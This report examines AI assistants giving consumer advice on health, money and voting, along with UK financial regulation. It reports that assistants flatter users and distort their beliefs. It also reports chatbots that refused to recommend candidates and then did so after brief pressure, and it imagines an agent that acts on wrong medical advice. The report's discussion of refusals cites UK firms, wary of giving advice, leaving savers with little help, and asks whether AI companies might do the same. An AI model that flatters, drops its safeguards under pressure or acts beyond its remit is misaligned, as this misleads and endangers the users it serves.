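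Following advice so readily is a problem only if the advice is bad, and in this trial it rarely was. The researchers used an automated filter to block harmful messages before participants saw them. They reviewed the flagged messages by hand and found that 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such message. Instructing the model to be safer did not reduce the rate.

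The advice did not make people measurably happier. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem reported slightly lower well-being than those who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the groups did not differ. About 6–8% of participants had developed clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, but this was equally common in both groups.

These results don't show that the advice was useless. The trial had no group that went without AI, and a chat about a favourite hobby is a demanding comparison because it is pleasant. Well-being after three weeks is also a weak test of advice, since good advice to leave a bad job may make someone more anxious for a while and bad advice to stay may bring relief. Each participant also had only one conversation, with a model from 2024.

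*When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reports two studies, with 210 participants in all, in which experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular replies on Reddit and found it more effective and warmer. They also preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. These ratings don't show what would happen to someone who followed the advice, but for many people the realistic alternative to an assistant is an internet forum rather than a counsellor.

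### Advice that bends to the user

An assistant can give harmful advice without making a factual mistake, by agreeing too readily with the user. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About 60% of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic or the University of Toronto, had Claude Opus 4.5 classify the conversations by whether they could do any of the following:

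- distort the user's beliefs, for instance when the assistant confirms a delusion
- replace the user's moral judgment, for instance when the user asks it to decide whether she is a good person
- take over the user's decisions, for instance when it scripts personal messages that the user sends unchanged.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software.

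When the assistant distorted a user's beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with the user rather than by inventing facts. It also made confident claims about people it knew only from the user's account, such as calling a partner a narcissist. Some users sent messages the assistant had written and later regretted it. A recurring complaint about these messages was that "it wasn't me".

Among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Companies partly train models on people's preferences, so they may be training assistants to give this kind of advice. Moderate and severe cases also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but the mix of people who chose to leave ratings may have changed.

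The study mostly measures the potential for harm in conversations. The researchers found signs of actual harm much less often. For instance, 0.018% of conversations showed that a user had acted against their own values. That is probably an underestimate, since people who regret following an assistant's advice may never go back to tell it. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't follow users over time or tell whether those users would have made the same decisions without Claude.

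*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports experiments comparing people who got advice about a personal conflict from a sycophantic model with people who got it from a non-sycophantic one. Those who got the sycophantic advice were less willing to try to repair the conflict. They also trusted the model more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to want to use it again. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may help explain the results.

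The experiment measured what people said they would do, and some who said they wouldn't apologise may have done so later. It shows what happens when a model flatters people, but not how often any particular assistant does this. Someone who is right may also have good reason not to apologise, though flattery makes it harder for her to find out whether she is right.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which people were less likely to adopt moral advice when the AI justified it badly. In their own study at Google DeepMind, 992 people discussed relationships with an AI every day for five days. How competent, useful and close people found the AI depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. Studies of single conversations, like the UK trial, could therefore miss effects that build up over weeks.

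### Which failure fits which question

None of these studies covered blood thinners before a tooth extraction, but they suggest that an assistant should ask the patient whether she has a metal heart valve, as SymptomAI asked about symptoms. If the assistant instead lists the rules for every drug and condition, she has to find the one that applies to her, and the Oxford participants were poor at that kind of choice.

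A tenant who mistakes a court summons for a landlord's notice (see section 1) would also give the assistant the wrong facts, though these studies didn't test legal advice. Tests that use accurate descriptions of legal problems would not reveal this mistake, so a company would need to watch real tenants use the assistant, ideally with copies of the papers they receive.

Flattery is probably the greatest danger for an employee who is thinking of leaving her job. The assistant hears only her side, and after several messages about an unreasonable manager, the answer she likes best may be that she should resign. Giving the assistant better knowledge of employment law would not fix that. It could ask her how long her savings would last and what she would say to a friend in the same position, but she might give that conversation a lower rating. In a UK trial, about 65% of people who discussed their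 careers said they had followed the advice.

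## Should consumer advice be held to a stricter standard? The example of UK financial advice

People often act on what an assistant tells them, and the advice is sometimes wrong or flattering. Whether the law should treat consumer advice more strictly than a professionally reviewed tool also depends on what people would do without the assistant and on what "stricter" means, which could be anything from a warning label to a ban. UK financial advice is a useful example because the law already separates general information from tailored advice, and in 2026 it gained a level in between.

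### Guidance, targeted support and advice

In the UK, a business needs authorisation from the financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), to give regulated financial advice. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI for the FCA's board, describes such advice as a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances. Guidance gives people information or narrows their options without making a personal recommendation.

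An adviser has to learn about a client's finances and aims before recommending anything, which makes advice expensive. Only about 9% of UK adults receive regulated advice in a year. The FCA acknowledges that many people cannot afford comprehensive advice and that free guidance provides limited support. Firms could help some of these people, but they are wary of giving specific help in case it counts as advice. The government estimates that 12.5 million people are saving too little for retirement.

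Since April 2026, firms with the right permission have been able to offer "targeted support", under rules that the FCA's board made final in February (FCA, *PS25/22*). A firm can now suggest what to do about a pension or investment to a group of customers who share certain characteristics. It does not have to assess whether the suggestion suits each person, but it must follow the Consumer Duty, FCA rules that require firms to act to deliver good outcomes for customers (A&O Shearman, *UK FCA Near-Final Rules On New Targeted Support For Pensions*). It should also have good reason to expect that customers will be better off than with no support (Purkess, 2025, *FCA confirms introduction of targeted support from spring 2026*). By one estimate, at least 18 million people could use the service within a decade (Baxter, 2025, *FCA's targeted support rules set to take effect from April 2026*).

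The FCA is also making it easier to advise on a single decision without reviewing a client's whole finances. Wraight (2026) reports in *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions* that the rules take effect on 2 June 2027. The FCA expects firms to offer more help to hundreds of thousands of people as a result (*Simpler rules set to give firms freedom to help people make decisions*, 2026).

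### One pension question at each level

Suppose a 45-year-old woman who earns £35,000 and pays the legal minimum into her workplace pension asks whether she should pay in more. She owes £6,000 on a credit card at 24% interest, and her employer will match extra pension contributions up to a limit.

If she looks for guidance, she might read on a website that each £80 of take-home pay she gives up puts £100 into her pension, because of tax relief. She might also read that some employers match contributions, that she normally can't touch the money until she is at least 57, and that people should usually clear expensive debts first. All of this is correct, but she has to work out how it fits together.

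With targeted support, her pension company might identify customers in their forties who pay only the minimum, and suggest that they raise their contributions to a certain share of their salary. This is probably good for most of them. But the company may not know about her credit card unless it asks, and a careful company would exclude people with expensive debts from the group.

A financial adviser would ask about both the debt and the employer. As long as the employer matches her contributions, £80 of take-home pay becomes £200 in the pension. Putting the same £80 towards the card would save her about £19 a year in interest. Beyond the employer's limit, £80 becomes only £100. If she later takes a quarter of that tax-free and pays 20% tax on the rest, she gets £85 plus any investment growth, which is unlikely to match the card's 24% interest. The adviser would therefore tell her to pay enough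 into the pension to get the full match and put the rest towards the card.

She could also paste her payslip and card statement into a general-purpose assistant. The answer might be as personal as the adviser's, and she would have it within a minute, possibly for free. But if she mentions only her salary and pension, the assistant would need to ask about her debts and any employer matching to give a good answer.

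| Source of help | What the answer is based on | What she can do if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | General facts | Usually little, because nobody recommended a course of action |
| Targeted support | What suits people like her | Complain to the firm, then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes for free |
| Full advice | Her own finances and aims | The same, and the firm must carry insurance for such claims |
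| General-purpose assistant | Whatever she tells it | No formal route under the financial rules, though general consumer law may help |

The FCA and the ombudsman have published a joint statement on how they will handle complaints about targeted support, according to CMS's *Targeted support*. A firm whose suggestion is wrong for a particular customer has therefore not necessarily broken the rules, provided it designed the customer group properly.

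### What the FCA has said about assistants

The FCA considers general-purpose chatbots to be outside its remit, but tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably be inside it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The rules for US medical software create a similar split (see section 3). Regulated firms told Mills they are not allowed to offer the kind of personal support that unregulated AI platforms can.

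Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, asked the companies behind these assistants for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" in an October 2026 speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*. She set no deadline, according to EconoTimes. Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said in Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) that the regulator will not push for new legislation.

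The FCA was firmer in November about AI agents, which can move or invest money as well as discuss it. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that a business cannot avoid the need for authorisation by calling itself a technology provider. The FCA lists financial advice among the activities that may require authorisation. It acknowledges that whether authorisation is needed is a complex question when a language model relies on personal context, and warns that it will use its powers if companies offer regulated services without authorisation.

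Some lawyers think existing law may already cover ordinary chatbots. The FCA holds that people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice, but Fatchett, in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that this position deserves serious scrutiny. He has a point, because UK financial law depends on what a business does, whatever technology it uses. An assistant that reads someone's pension statement and tells them to move the money into a particular fund seems to do what an adviser does. However, many answers about money do not concern a particular investment, and the law covers only activities that a company carries on "by way of business". It is not obvious how that test applies to a company that sells access to an assistant for every purpose.

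Mills recommended that the FCA review these questions within three to six months of his July report and then decide whether to change its guidance, ask the government to change the law or leave things as they are. By October the FCA was taking up six of his seven main recommendations.

### Reasons for a stricter standard

When a professional uses an assistant, they may catch a bad answer before it causes harm. Consumers have no such check on the advice they get, but they may still be protected when they act on it. In the UK, anyone who wants to give up a final-salary pension worth more than £30,000 must first take regulated advice, wherever they got the idea. The law therefore protects people from one of the worst pension mistakes without controlling what an assistant may tell them. Other mistakes are easy to reverse. If the woman with the credit card raises her contributions, she can usually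 lower them again within a month or two. The lack of a reviewer matters most when someone can take a step alone and can't undo it, as when a patient stops taking a blood thinner.

Another reason is that users often cannot tell whether an answer is right, which is also one of the main reasons for licensing doctors and financial advisers. In a survey of 5,026 people for the Mills Review, 26% trusted AI to admit when it didn't know something or to avoid misleading them. The other 74% were more aware of its limits, but knowing that assistants make mistakes doesn't help someone find the mistake in a particular answer. The woman can ask her employer whether it matches contributions, but she will find it much harder to judge a forecast of her pension's value in 20 years. If users can't check the answers, someone who can should test the assistant before users rely on it.

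People who ask for help may also be in distress or short of money. Mills found that 17% of people managing debts used AI to do so, compared with 12% of people managing savings and 7% of those dealing with bills and subscriptions. Someone in debt has less money to absorb a mistake, and a frightened person may leave out important facts. But the same person is also the least able to pay for an adviser if the assistant refuses to answer. Distress is therefore a better reason to require an assistant to notice signs of trouble and point the user to free debt advice than to stop it from discussing debt. In *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, Grice (2026) reports a related criticism from Rusu that some regulated firms have built AI tools that exclude vulnerable consumers.

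A model's mistake can also repeat across millions of users. Suppose a million people ask the same pension question and the chance of a wrong answer is 1%. If they ask separate advisers whose mistakes are unrelated, almost certainly between 9,700 and 10,300 people will get a wrong answer. If they all ask one model that gives everyone the same answer, there is a 99% chance that nobody is misled and a 1% chance that everybody is. The average is 10,000 wrong answers in both cases, but the model could mislead a hundred times that many people at once. Shared advice could also affect markets. Mills warns that similar models may lead many people to make the same financial choices at the same time.

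Real models are somewhere between these extremes because they respond to details and vary their answers. A shared mistake is also easier to correct, since the company can fix it for everyone once somebody notices, whereas nobody can retrain thousands of advisers overnight. So the danger of repeated mistakes is a good reason to test models before release and to report failures quickly. Rusu wants major incident reports from financial firms to include significant AI failures and near misses. But professionally reviewed tools can also repeat mistakes, so this danger does not by itself justify a stricter rule for consumer advice.

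Finally, licensed advisers owe duties to their clients and carry insurance, and assistants do not. In the 2017 British Steel pension case, almost 8,000 scheme members gave up guaranteed pensions, mostly after taking regulated advice, and the FCA later found that nearly half of the advice was unsuitable. Licensing did not prevent the bad advice, but the steelworkers could claim compensation, and the FCA set up a scheme to make the firms review their advice and pay for losses. Someone who gave up a similar benefit because of a chatbot's advice would find it much harder to recover the money.

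Only 40% of the people in Mills's survey knew that they would have no formal recourse if a general-purpose assistant's financial advice went wrong. In a smaller FCA survey of 18- to 40-year-olds who owned or were considering investments, 44% of the younger respondents believed that financial information from AI was regulated, according to EconoTimes. People who expect to be protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

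### Reasons against

The most important objection to a stricter standard is that it would leave many people with no advice, or worse advice. When a rule stops an assistant from answering, few of its users will hire a financial adviser instead. Most will probably guess, ask a relative, search social media or do nothing. Doing nothing can be expensive. The FCA estimates that UK households keep about £300 billion in accounts that pay low interest. An assistant that told people to move some of it to a better savings account could do a lot of good with little risk, even if some details were wrong.

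This objection assumes that assistants help, which has to be shown for each kind of question. In the Oxford experiment on medical scenarios, people who used a chatbot did no better than those who used their usual methods (see section 7). Mills's survey measured what people use and trust, so it cannot show whether they end up better off. If an assistant makes people's decisions worse, the shortage of advisers is not a reason to exempt it from a stricter standard.

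Adults also have a right to make their own decisions, including bad ones. A participant in one of the FCA's focus groups said of AI suggestions, "at the end of the day, it's my decision". Forcing her to pay for an adviser before she may hear a suggestion treats her as unable to weigh it. But respect for her choices doesn't count against every rule. If an assistant wrongly tells her that her employer won't match her pension contributions, she is choosing based on a falsehood, and a test that catches the error leaves her freer to decide. The right to decide is also weaker when other people depend on the decision, such as a husband who expected to live on the same pension.

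Limits on what an assistant may say restrict speech as well as a service. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the US Supreme Court allowed a publisher to sell investment newsletters even though his company had lost its registration as an investment adviser. The Court held that the law on investment advisers did not cover the newsletters because they gave all readers the same advice. It did not decide whether the Constitution protected them. This reasoning helps newspapers more than assistants, because an assistant can tailor its answer to one person's finances, much as an adviser does. European human rights law, which also applies in the UK, protects people's freedom to receive information but allows restrictions that are necessary and proportionate.

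Free speech is therefore a strong argument against banning assistants from discussing a subject, but a weak one against holding a company responsible for a product it sells as personal advice. It can also be an argument against requiring warnings. In *NIFLA v. Becerra*, which would probably shape a challenge to the Illinois therapy law, the Supreme Court sided with pregnancy centres over notices that California had required them to display. A short factual statement that the FCA does not regulate an assistant would be much easier to defend than a notice about a disputed subject.

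Refusals and warnings also have drawbacks, which are easy to overlook because people who get no help seldom complain to a regulator. UK firms had clear reasons to avoid anything that might count as advice, and ordinary savers got so little help that the government and the FCA had to create targeted support. An AI company under the same rules might well do the same. A warning that appears under every answer doesn't tell users which answers to doubt. In one trial, the doctors who made better use of ChatGPT's advice had a separate rating for each recommendation (see section 6).

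Finally, an error in a professional's tool can also harm many people. In 2016 British regulators announced that a heart-risk calculator in software used by many family doctors had been giving some patients the wrong score, possibly since 2009. Doctors use such scores to help decide whether to prescribe statins. They could question any score, but they used the calculator to avoid doing the sums themselves, and a slightly wrong score looks much like a correct one. A regulator that watches only consumer products could miss errors like this for years. Still, a doctor's involvement has some value even when she misses the error, because she knows the patient and can be held to account.

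### Forms that strictness can take

Most of these arguments support some kinds of strict rule and not others. The table applies six possible rules to the woman's pension question.

| Form | What it would mean for her question | Arguments that support it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | The assistant may not recommend what she should do | Severe and irreversible harm, if she would be better off without the assistant | She may get no help at all |
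| Required reviewer | An adviser approves the answer before she sees it | Nobody else can stop an error before she acts | She has to wait, and someone has to pay the adviser |
| Testing before release | The company shows that the assistant handles questions like hers well | Users can't judge answers, and one mistake can reach millions | Test users may differ from real ones |
| Duty of care | The company must take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm | Some users are in distress or short of money | Companies may not know what counts as reasonable |
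| Liability | The company pays if its bad advice costs her money | Licensed advisers already have to do so | Companies may refuse difficult questions |
| Disclosure | The assistant tells her that it is unregulated and that she may have no recourse | People wrongly believe they have protection, and adults have a right to an informed choice | The advice itself gets no better |

A ban is the option this example supports least. It would make sense for a product that leaves people worse off than they would be without it and does harm they can't undo. Illinois made that judgment about AI therapy. Nobody has shown that AI answers to questions about pension contributions do this kind of harm, and a wrong answer to most of those questions is fairly easy to correct.

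Requiring a reviewer makes more sense for rare, high-stakes decisions. The UK rule on final-salary pensions requires advice before a transfer, when the scheme can check that the person has taken it. Having an adviser approve every answer about pensions, including the many that nobody acts on, would be far more expensive. Even under the existing rule, people with modest pensions may struggle to find an affordable adviser who will take their case. The steelworkers' experience suggests that a regulator should check the quality of the reviewers' work.

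Testing before release fits the example best. A regulator could have real people put the woman's question to an assistant. Their notes would include her credit card debt, but they would be told to mention it only if the assistant asked. The regulator could then measure how often the assistant asks about the debt and how often people reach a sensible decision. One round of tests protects every later user, so the cost per person is small, though the company would have to repeat the tests when it changed the model. Testing also suits professionally reviewed tools, and it would have been the check most likely to catch the error in the heart-risk calculator.

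Liability is harder to set at the right level. If the maker of a free assistant had to compensate users as an adviser does, it would have to charge for the risk or stop answering. One compromise is to make the company liable if it skipped reasonable tests or left a known fault uncorrected, but not for every wrong answer. That would reward careful companies, but users would have to prove the company's failure, which is difficult without its records. An ombudsman with the power to demand those records could help, as could requiring the company to prove it ran the tests.

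So far the FCA relies on voluntary disclosure for general-purpose assistants. This addresses a problem, since many users are wrong about whether they have protection. The FCA could repeat its survey after companies add disclaimers, to see whether more people know if they are protected. But the woman could read a perfect disclaimer and still get an answer that ignores her credit card. The FCA also expects AI companies to back their disclaimers with operational safeguards. These may eventually include tests of this kind, but the FCA has not required such tests.

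The Designated Activities Regime gives the government an option between voluntary disclaimers and full authorisation. It lets the Treasury bring a specific activity under FCA rules without requiring every company that carries it out to become an authorised firm. Personal recommendations about pensions from a general-purpose assistant might be such an activity. The FCA could then require the company providing the assistant to test those recommendations and handle complaints about them, without applying all the rules for an advice firm.

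The UK could also narrow the gap by relaxing the rules for regulated firms. Mills suggests that if AI becomes more capable and makes fewer errors, the FCA should reconsider whether firms can use it to give more individual help than targeted support allows. The woman's pension company could then take her credit card into account, and she would keep her right to complain. He also recommends a trusted public-interest AI service to help people with their finances. Either change would give people a safer alternative and let them keep the assistants they already use, but it would help only those who switched.

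Some of these forms transfer to other kinds of advice better than others. Whether an employee should resign has no agreed right answer (see section 6), so testers could not mark an assistant's final recommendation right or wrong. A court would face the same difficulty if she resigned, regretted it and sued. A duty to ask sensible questions and avoid flattery is therefore probably more useful to her than liability for the outcome.

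## One model in several products: why use is hard to classify

Any stricter rule for consumer advice, whether it requires testing, disclosure or a reviewer, needs a way to tell which uses it covers. This is hard when one company offers closely related assistants to patients, doctors and hospital administrators. For example, all of OpenAI's 2026 health products could answer the question about blood thinners, but each has a different stated purpose.

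### Four versions of ChatGPT

By July 2026, more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI. Most of them were using the ordinary assistant. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a separate consumer product that became available to a small group of testers in January. In July the company opened a revised version, Health in ChatGPT, to adults in the US.

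OpenAI also has two versions of ChatGPT for professional work. One is free for individual clinicians and is described in OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians*. The other, ChatGPT for Healthcare, is for hospitals and other organisations. They can now connect it to patient records in Epic, a widely used record system, according to OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026).

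| | ChatGPT | Health in ChatGPT | ChatGPT for Clinicians | ChatGPT for Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Any task | Helping people understand and manage their health | Evidence review, documentation and research | Clinical, research and administrative work |
| Model (July 2026) | GPT-5.5 Instant, or GPT-5.6 Sol for paying users | The same | OpenAI names none | OpenAI names none |
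| Health data | Whatever the user enters | Also connected medical records and Apple Health | Patient data only under a privacy contract | Hospital records, under a privacy contract |
| Check on users | None specific to health | Logged-in US adults | Provider number and licence | The organisation controls access |
| Added safeguards | None specific to health data | Extra encryption; asks before using records | Citations to medical sources | Access by role, audit logs, links back to the patient's chart |

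The two consumer versions run on the same models, so a patient who connects her records gives ChatGPT more information about her but doesn't change the model that answers. OpenAI uses feedback from the same network of physicians to improve both the consumer and professional versions, and describes all its health products as supporting professionals rather than replacing them. No one at OpenAI checks answers in any of the four versions before the user sees them.

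Privacy law already treats these products differently. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, binds hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. A clinician who wants to enter patient data into an OpenAI product therefore needs a contract in which OpenAI accepts some of HIPAA's duties. HIPAA generally doesn't cover consumer apps, so a patient's record can lose the law's protection when she connects it to ChatGPT herself.

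### What people do with the product

In January OpenAI said that ChatGPT Health was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The company kept health conversations in a separate space with their own memory, and planned to suggest that users move there if they raised a health topic elsewhere in ChatGPT.

OpenAI found that more than 70% of the testers' health conversations took place outside the separate space, often because a health question came up while they were doing something else, such as looking for recipes. A law that applied only to the dedicated product would not have covered most of the health advice they received. OpenAI concluded that the separate space was an unnecessary step. Since July, users have been able to let ChatGPT use information about their medicines and test results in any conversation, so the boundary between the health product and the general assistant has largely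 gone. The July announcement doesn't repeat the sentence about diagnosis and treatment, though OpenAI still advises people to discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider.

A regulator could look past a product's stated purpose by requiring companies to monitor how people actually use it. OpenAI already runs automated monitors on health conversations. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the share of answers with at least one possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. This is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't give the starting share. A fall from 1% to 0.29% would still leave 2.9 million flagged answers in every billion, and ChatGPT handles billions of health messages a week. The monitors also can't flag a fact the patient never mentioned, such as her metal heart valve, or observe what she does with the answer.

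Monitoring is even less reliable for rare uses. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 Claude conversations from one week and found that people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations. That is at most about 25 conversations in the sample. An automated classifier that wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000 would produce the same figure even if nobody had asked. A rare use can still involve many people. If one in 10,000 of the people who ask ChatGPT about health each week asked whether to stop taking a blood thinner, that would be 30,000 people.

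### Conversations that change

A conversation that starts with recipes can turn into tailored medical advice (see section 3). A patient may ask ChatGPT for soft meals to eat after having a tooth out, mention that she takes apixaban, and then ask whether to take tomorrow's tablet. If she has connected her records, ChatGPT may be able to find apixaban in her list of medicines before she mentions it.

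One remedy is to use a classifier to detect sensitive conversations and apply stricter rules to them. But even a good classifier would raise many false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains tailored advice about a medicine, and the classifier catches 95% of these but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would flag 950 of the 1,000 that contain such advice and 9,990 that don't, so about 9% of its flags would be correct.

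Detection works better as a trigger for questions than as a trigger for human review. A pharmacist who had to read every flagged conversation would spend most of her time reading about recipes, whereas a false alarm would take only a few seconds if the assistant just asked which medicine the patient takes and why. But detection would still miss 50 of the conversations that matter, and those patients would get no extra protection.

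A model can also stop following its built-in rules as a conversation continues. Before the US midterm elections, NPR asked five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York races. All five refused at first, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's story. After NPR told them the voter was in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini listed candidates for both a liberal and a conservative voter within two or three prompts, though none did so for an independent. Anthropic replied that Claude's lists were responses to the criteria in the prompts. That may be a fair description, but a regulator that tested only the first replies would have recorded five refusals.

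### The same advice to different people

The same answer can also be safe for one person and dangerous for another. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) gives the example of telling someone how long a healthy person can live without food. The answer may be harmless to a curious reader, but it could encourage someone with an eating disorder to go without food.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tried to measure how much a user's circumstances affect the safety of an AI's answer. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 48 questions about health and money, without saying who was asking. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice had invented profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and a chronic illness. Another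 model, OpenAI's o3, then scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for the person in a profile.

| User's vulnerability | Score without the profile | Score with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 (safe) | 5–6 |
| Medium | 5 | About 4 for health; about the same as without the profile for money |
| High | 5 | 3 (somewhat unsafe) |

The answers were the same in both columns, so the whole difference came from what the judge knew about the user. An evaluation based on an average user would have rated as safe much of the advice that was unsafe for the most vulnerable people.

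People can describe their circumstances when they ask, so the researchers ran a second study in which the questions included one, three or five facts about the user. For highly vulnerable users, the score rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score without the profile. It made little difference whether the facts came from regular users of language models, who ranked what they would be most likely to mention, or from professionals, who ranked what mattered most for safe advice. For health, the two lists shared an average of 4.5 of their top five facts. This overlap seems more hopeful than the Oxford experiment, where people often left out important symptoms (see section 7), but people in this study only predicted what they would mention.

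The exact scores may be unreliable. Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's ratings against human experts' ratings, and o3 may give almost any advice a lower score once it has details of a person's debts and illness. Each test also had only one message and one reply, so the models could not ask a question and use the answer. But the pattern was consistent across all three models and both subjects, which makes it more credible than any single score.

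In a system of risk tiers, a category such as "financial advice" therefore covers people who face very different risks. A regulator could ask companies to report results for vulnerable users separately, as the researchers recommend for evaluations. Applying a stricter tier to those users would be harder, because the company would first have to find out who is ill, isolated or in debt.

Connected records give the assistant more context without requiring the patient to remember everything. But OpenAI warns that they may be incomplete or out of date, and may still list a medicine the patient has stopped taking. Medical records may also omit whether a patient lives alone, which matters if an assistant tells her to watch for bleeding overnight.

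### People who say they are professionals

Anyone can type "I'm a dentist" into a general-purpose assistant, which usually has no way to verify the claim. If the assistant answers as if the claim is true, a patient can get an answer meant for someone able to check it. If it ignores the claim, a real dentist gets less useful answers.

Applicants to ChatGPT for Clinicians give their National Provider Identifier, a number that the US government assigns to healthcare providers, and an outside company verifies their licence. The number alone proves little because anyone can look it up in a public register. The licence check is much stronger, but it doesn't stop a verified user from sharing a login with someone else.

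Verification can also exclude qualified professionals. OpenAI lists physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists as eligible, but not dentists. So the dentist who asks whether her patient should skip a dose appears to have no access to this version, though the FDA would count her as a health care professional.

More importantly, a licence doesn't show what its holder is using the model for. A pharmacist may use her professional account to ask about her own tablets, and then nobody else checks the answer. She can also switch to her ordinary ChatGPT workspace to ask about a customer. A rule that put the two accounts in different tiers would misclassify both uses.

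Hospitals can control access for everyone they employ, but not all their staff are clinicians. OpenAI allows administrators and support staff to use ChatGPT for Healthcare to draft letters and summarise information. If a receptionist uses it to write to a patient about preparing for an extraction, the letter may be sent without a clinician reviewing it, even though the product is meant for professional use.

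How widely a safety result applies also depends on who reads the response. In OpenAI's test of ChatGPT with hospital records, physicians marked the response safe in 99.1% of 4,363 ratings across 27 clinical uses. The tasks included preparing for a visit and reviewing medicines, where a clinician can open the chart and correct a mistake. A patient reading the same response might not notice a missing drug, so the hospital result doesn't automatically apply to the consumer product.

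### When a developer changes the product

Developers can build OpenAI's models into their own clinical software through its API, the interface that lets one program use another. OpenAI suggests uses such as summarising charts and coordinating care. The developer writes the standing instructions, chooses the data and designs the screen. A model that behaves well in ChatGPT may behave differently in a developer's product because some of ChatGPT's safeguards are in the app rather than the model.

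A dispute over election information shows how this can complicate a test. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of seven AI products, using questions that people commonly type into Google. By late October 2026, the study had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of an October sample of answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact. In 5.9% of the sampled answers, the mistake could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

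Claude's answers on voting rules were wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic objected that the testers had done part of their research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. Bot Mutiny reports that the testers replied that they had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. This is a reasonable reply, though it rests on an internal comparison. Anthropic also said it had recently updated the default instructions on Claude.ai to improve answers to people seeking voting advice, which confirms that the app's behaviour can change without a new model.

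AI companies made the same objection in 2024, and it was partly right. Proof News had found wrong answers about voting when it tested models through their APIs. It then put six of the questions to the consumer apps. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Meta AI and Google's Gemini avoided the errors by sending people to an official website or a search engine. ChatGPT and Claude answered some questions better than their API versions had. For example, both correctly said that Texas bans campaign clothing near polling places, but neither sent users to voting websites as the companies had promised.

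Testers should therefore use the same product as the public and say which version they tested. API results still matter, because a voter-information app that relies on Claude without the safeguards in Anthropic's own app may give its users the answers that Anthropic considers unrepresentative.

A model maker can try to control such changes through its usage policy and can tell developers which safeguards they must add, but it often can't see whether they have added them. A regulator could instead hold the developer responsible for the finished product. However, a small developer may not know which protections were part of the app and which are part of the model.

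### Agents that act on their own advice

An agent may give advice and then carry it out. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells a patient to skip tomorrow's apixaban, deletes the reminder on her phone and messages her dentist that she has stopped the drug. She now has to notice the mistake and undo it, whereas advice alone would have had no effect until she acted on it.

The usual remedy is to ask for confirmation first. Before ChatGPT takes an action that could reveal connected health information through another service, OpenAI's safeguards check that the sharing matches what the user asked for. ChatGPT may also ask the user to confirm some sensitive actions. These checks protect her privacy but don't test the advice, so a message to the dentist can match her request and still report a dangerous decision.

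Confirmation also makes the patient the reviewer, although she asked because she didn't know the answer. She can check that the message is going to the right dentist, but she probably can't judge whether apixaban should be in it. People who see many confirmation requests may stop reading them. For access to health records, OpenAI lets users choose "always allow", which turns off the permission prompts.

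A rule could set stricter duties for actions that are hard to reverse, but reversibility also depends on context. A cancelled pharmacy order can usually be placed again, but a patient who took her last tablet that morning may miss doses before the new order arrives.

### Should the law regulate models, developers or uses?

In their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue against regulating the model itself, even though its uses are hard to classify. One of their examples is an email that a criminal uses to trick people into visiting a fake website. The email may be identical to a company's honest marketing, because the harmful part is the website. A model can't distinguish the two from the request alone.

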